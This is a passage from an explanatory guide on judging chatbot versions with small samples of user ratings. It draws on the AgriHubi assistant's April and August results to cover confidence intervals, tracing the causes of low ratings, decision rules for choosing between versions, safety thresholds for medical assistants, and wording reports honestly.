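Suppose the team requires 80% good responses and gets 12 good ones out of 30. The Wilson interval is 25% to 58%, entirely below 80%, so the version fails. An assistant whose true share of good responses is 40% will fail this test almost every time.

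Passing is much harder, because at least 29 of the 30 responses must be good for the lower end of the interval to lie above 80%. An assistant that truly gives 90% good responses would manage that only 18% of the time. A round of 30 can therefore be enough to reject a bad version, but it is usually too small to show that a good one exceeds 80%.

Hasan and colleagues set no standard for AgriHubi. If they had required a mean rating of 4, the August version would have failed, because the interval for its mean ends at 3.34 if the ratings are independent, and at 3.99 even if only five people gave them. If they had required users to rate half of the answers 4 or 5, the result would depend on the number of users. In August, users rated 14 of 47 answers (30%) 4 or 5, with an interval of 19% to 44% if the ratings are independent. With ten users and the intraclass correlation of 0.3 assumed earlier,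 the interval widens to roughly 15% to 51%, which just includes half.

### Why answers fail

Low ratings identify the responses that went wrong, but developers have to read those responses and the users' comments to find out why. The AgriHubi team could not have known from April's count of 31 low ratings alone whether to replace the model or repair the document search.

Since AgriHubi's database also keeps the passages that the system retrieved for each question, a developer can trace each low rating to its cause. The collection may lack the information, the search may have missed it, or the search may have found it and the model may not have used it. The answer may also be correct, but the user disliked its length or the wait. Each cause needs a different fix, and one person can read 31 cases in a day.

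A developer can also test a suspected cause on a single case. If the search seems to have missed a document, the developer can paste the right passage into the prompt and ask the question again. If several attempts with the passage succeed and several without it fail, the search was at fault for that question. One attempt of each kind is not enough, because the model can answer the same prompt differently each time.

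Close reading can reliably identify why answers failed, but it gives only a rough estimate of how often each cause occurs. If the search had missed the right document in 12 of the 31 cases, that cause could account for 24% to 56% of all such low-rated answers. That estimate is usually precise enough to choose what to repair first, unless two causes are about equally common.

Comments also miss some problems. A user who doesn't know the correct sowing date won't complain about a wrong one, and dissatisfied users may leave without commenting. Hasan and colleagues found that people had to review the answers to catch subtle errors in meaning and terminology. At least some reviewers should know the subject, and they should also read a sample of the highly rated answers.

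### Choosing without significance

Many small studies end without a significant difference, and the team still has to run one version or the other. The case for taking the higher-scoring one runs as follows:

1. The team must use one of the two versions. Keeping the old one is also a choice.
2. The versions cost the same, and the team can switch back at any time.
3. The comparison favours neither version except by chance.
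4. If the versions are equally good, it makes no difference to users which one the team picks.
5. The only harmful mistake is therefore to pick the worse version, and the higher-scoring version is less likely to be the worse one.

The statisticians Daniel Schwartz and Joseph Lellouch made this argument for medical trials in 1967. According to the James Lind Library's *Conceptualizing two types of randomized control trials*, they proposed that a trial meant to choose between treatments should control only the probability of recommending the inferior one. This cuts the required number of patients by more than half. Few medical researchers adopted the idea, possibly because companies ran most trials to get products approved, and evidence of superiority at the usual error rates helps them win approval.

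The same reasoning later appeared in marketing. Feit and Berman (2018), in *Test & Roll*, studied companies that try two e-mails or web pages on some customers and send the better one to the rest. When the company has no prior reason to favour either option and gives both to equal numbers of people, the most profitable rule is to pick the winner. If the better version leads by a true difference d, the chance of picking the worse one is:

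chance of the wrong choice = 1 − Φ( d / (s × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)) )

Here, s is the standard deviation of a single rating, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of ratings of the two versions, and Φ(x) is the share of the normal curve below x. Multiplying this chance by d gives the average loss. The table compares the rule with a stricter one, switching only if the new version is significantly better. The table assumes 50 ratings of each version and a standard deviation of 1.3.

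| New version is truly better by | Chance that it scores lower | Average loss, higher score wins | Average loss, switch only if significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 35% | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| 0.3 | 12% | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 3% | 0.01 | 0.26 |

Picking the version with the higher score often leads to the wrong choice when the versions are nearly equal, but the loss is small. When the difference is large, wrong choices are rare. The average loss therefore never exceeds about 0.04 of a point, whatever the true difference. The stricter rule can lose up to 0.27 because it keeps rejecting real improvements. It does better when the new version is worse, since it then almost never switches, while picking the higher scorer can lose up to 0.04.

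Manski and Tetenov (2019), in *Trial Size for Near-Optimal Choice Between Surveillance and Aggressive Treatment*, apply this measure of loss to a melanoma trial. The investigators had accepted a 17% chance of missing a five-percentage-point difference in three-year survival, an average loss of 0.17 × 5 = 0.85 points. Manski and Tetenov calculate that 244 patients per treatment would have kept the average loss within that limit, while the trial assigned about 970 to each. *Smaller clinical trials for decision making*, a case study of another trial, found that reducing the sample often removed the significant result but had little effect on the decision whether to adopt the treatment.

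Vickers, Van Calster and colleagues (2023), in *Decision curve analysis*, say that anyone forced to decide should choose the option with the highest expected utility, whatever the p-value. Armitage (1998), in *Attitudes in Clinical Trials*, thought it too simple to treat a trial as a selection procedure. He wrote that doctors rarely change a therapy as an immediate result of one trial, least of all because of the sign of a difference that is not significant, and that they still need some assessment of probability to interpret it. This is a strong objection in medicine, where thousands of doctors read a trial alongside other evidence and decide for themselves. It is weaker for a team that controls which version all its users get and can reverse the decision the next day. It applies again once the team publishes the result, because readers will use the numbers for their own decisions.

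Choosing whichever version scores higher assumes that the team had no earlier reason to favor either one. Suppose that most of a team's past edits made its assistant worse, with an average change of −0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.2. If the team combines that record with a comparison whose standard error is 0.26, a new edit should lead by about 0.17 before the team adopts it.

### A prompt, a larger model and a medical assistant

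A changed sentence in a prompt meets the conditions best. Both versions cost the same to run, and the developers can restore the old sentence within minutes. The condition most likely to fail is that the comparison is fair. Suppose the new prompt is truly 0.1 worse, but easier questions in the second round add 0.3 to its score. With 50 ratings of each version, the team picks the worse prompt 78% of the time, compared with 35% in a fair comparison. With 500 ratings of each, the easier questions lead the team to pick the worse prompt 99% of the time. The rule is safe only if the team randomises between the versions or gives both the same questions. If the versions tie, the team should choose the shorter prompt, because a useless edit can make the prompt longer and harder to maintain.

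Feit and Berman also give a formula for how many people to include in the test. It balances what the company learns against the harm of showing half the testers the worse option. Suppose an assistant will answer 1,000 questions before its next update, its ratings have a standard deviation of 1.3, and a version's true quality typically differs from the average by 0.2. The formula then gives about 76 ratings of each version. A conventional test that could detect a gain of 0.2 would need about 660 of each, or 1,320 in total, which is more than the 1,000 questions available. The formula leaves out the cost of collecting ratings, so a team that pays its raters should collect fewer.

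A larger model such as PORO-2-70B is slower and needs more hardware, so the team should decide in advance how large a gain would justify these drawbacks, and switch if the observed gain is larger. If the team sets that threshold at 0.2 of a point, a gain of 0.35 favours the larger model and a gain of 0.15 does not, even if the 0.15 is significant. Manski and Tetenov treat side effects in the same way. In the melanoma trial, surgical removal of lymph nodes can cause chronic swelling, which they count as a loss of one-fifth of the value of surviving and subtract, weighted by its probability, from the benefit of surgery. In a live test of a chatbot, the ratings already include users' annoyance at slow responses, so the team should subtract only the cost of the hardware. If it would have to buy the hardware outright, it should collect more ratings first, because the decision would be hard to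 reverse.

The simple rule suits a medical assistant poorly, because an average rating leaves out most of what matters. One dangerous answer about a drug dose can outweigh a thousand slightly clearer ones, and a small study will probably not contain one. Suppose the old version has given 10,000 answers and the new one 50, all properly checked, with no serious harm from either. By the rule of three, the approximate 95% upper bound on the rate of serious harm is 0.03% for the old version and 6% for the new one. A higher rating for the new version does not make up for knowing so much less about its safety.

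Even a statistically significant gain in clarity would not show that the new version is safe. The team needs to set a limit on the rate of harmful errors beforehand and have clinicians check enough answers to show that the new version stays below it. McKinney and colleagues describe progressively stronger kinds of evidence, starting with tests on past cases, then running the system silently alongside normal care, and finally a randomised comparison with routine care. Manski and Tetenov restrict their argument to choices between treatments already in use, and note that trials for drug approval may also have to account for legal constraints and the incentives of the companies that run them. A team could still use the simple rule for a minor choice between two versions that have both passed the safety checks, such as how to lay out a list of clinic opening hours.

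### Wording for a report

A team that ships the higher-scoring version doesn't have to claim that it is better, and its report should keep the decision apart from the evidence. AgriHubi's published data support sentences like these:

- "In August, testers still found errors on highly technical questions and weak answers in Swedish." This reports faults that exist and makes no claim about how common they are.
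- "The mean rating was 2.6 in April (67 ratings) and 2.9 in August (47 ratings). If the ratings are independent, the 95% interval for the difference is −0.2 to +0.8." A reader can see both the apparent gain and how uncertain it is.
- "Users gave the top rating to 2 of 67 answers in April and 10 of 47 in August, but different questions or raters may have contributed to the rise." The sentence keeps the most striking change in the table without assigning it a cause.

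The data do not support the following sentences, even though each of them may be true:

- "Users found the August version markedly better." Nobody in the study is reported to have compared the two versions, the interval for the gain includes zero, and the share of 4s and 5s barely moved.
- "Better document search improved the answers more than the larger model did." The team changed both between the rounds. It could write instead that it believes the search mattered more, and describe the faults in the retrieved passages that led it to think so.
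- "AgriHubi is ready to help farmers make decisions." Users rated 18 of the 47 August answers 1 or 2, and the paper does not report how many of those users farmed. To support this sentence, the team would have to set a pass mark in advance, recruit farmers, and have an agronomist check the answers that they rated highly.
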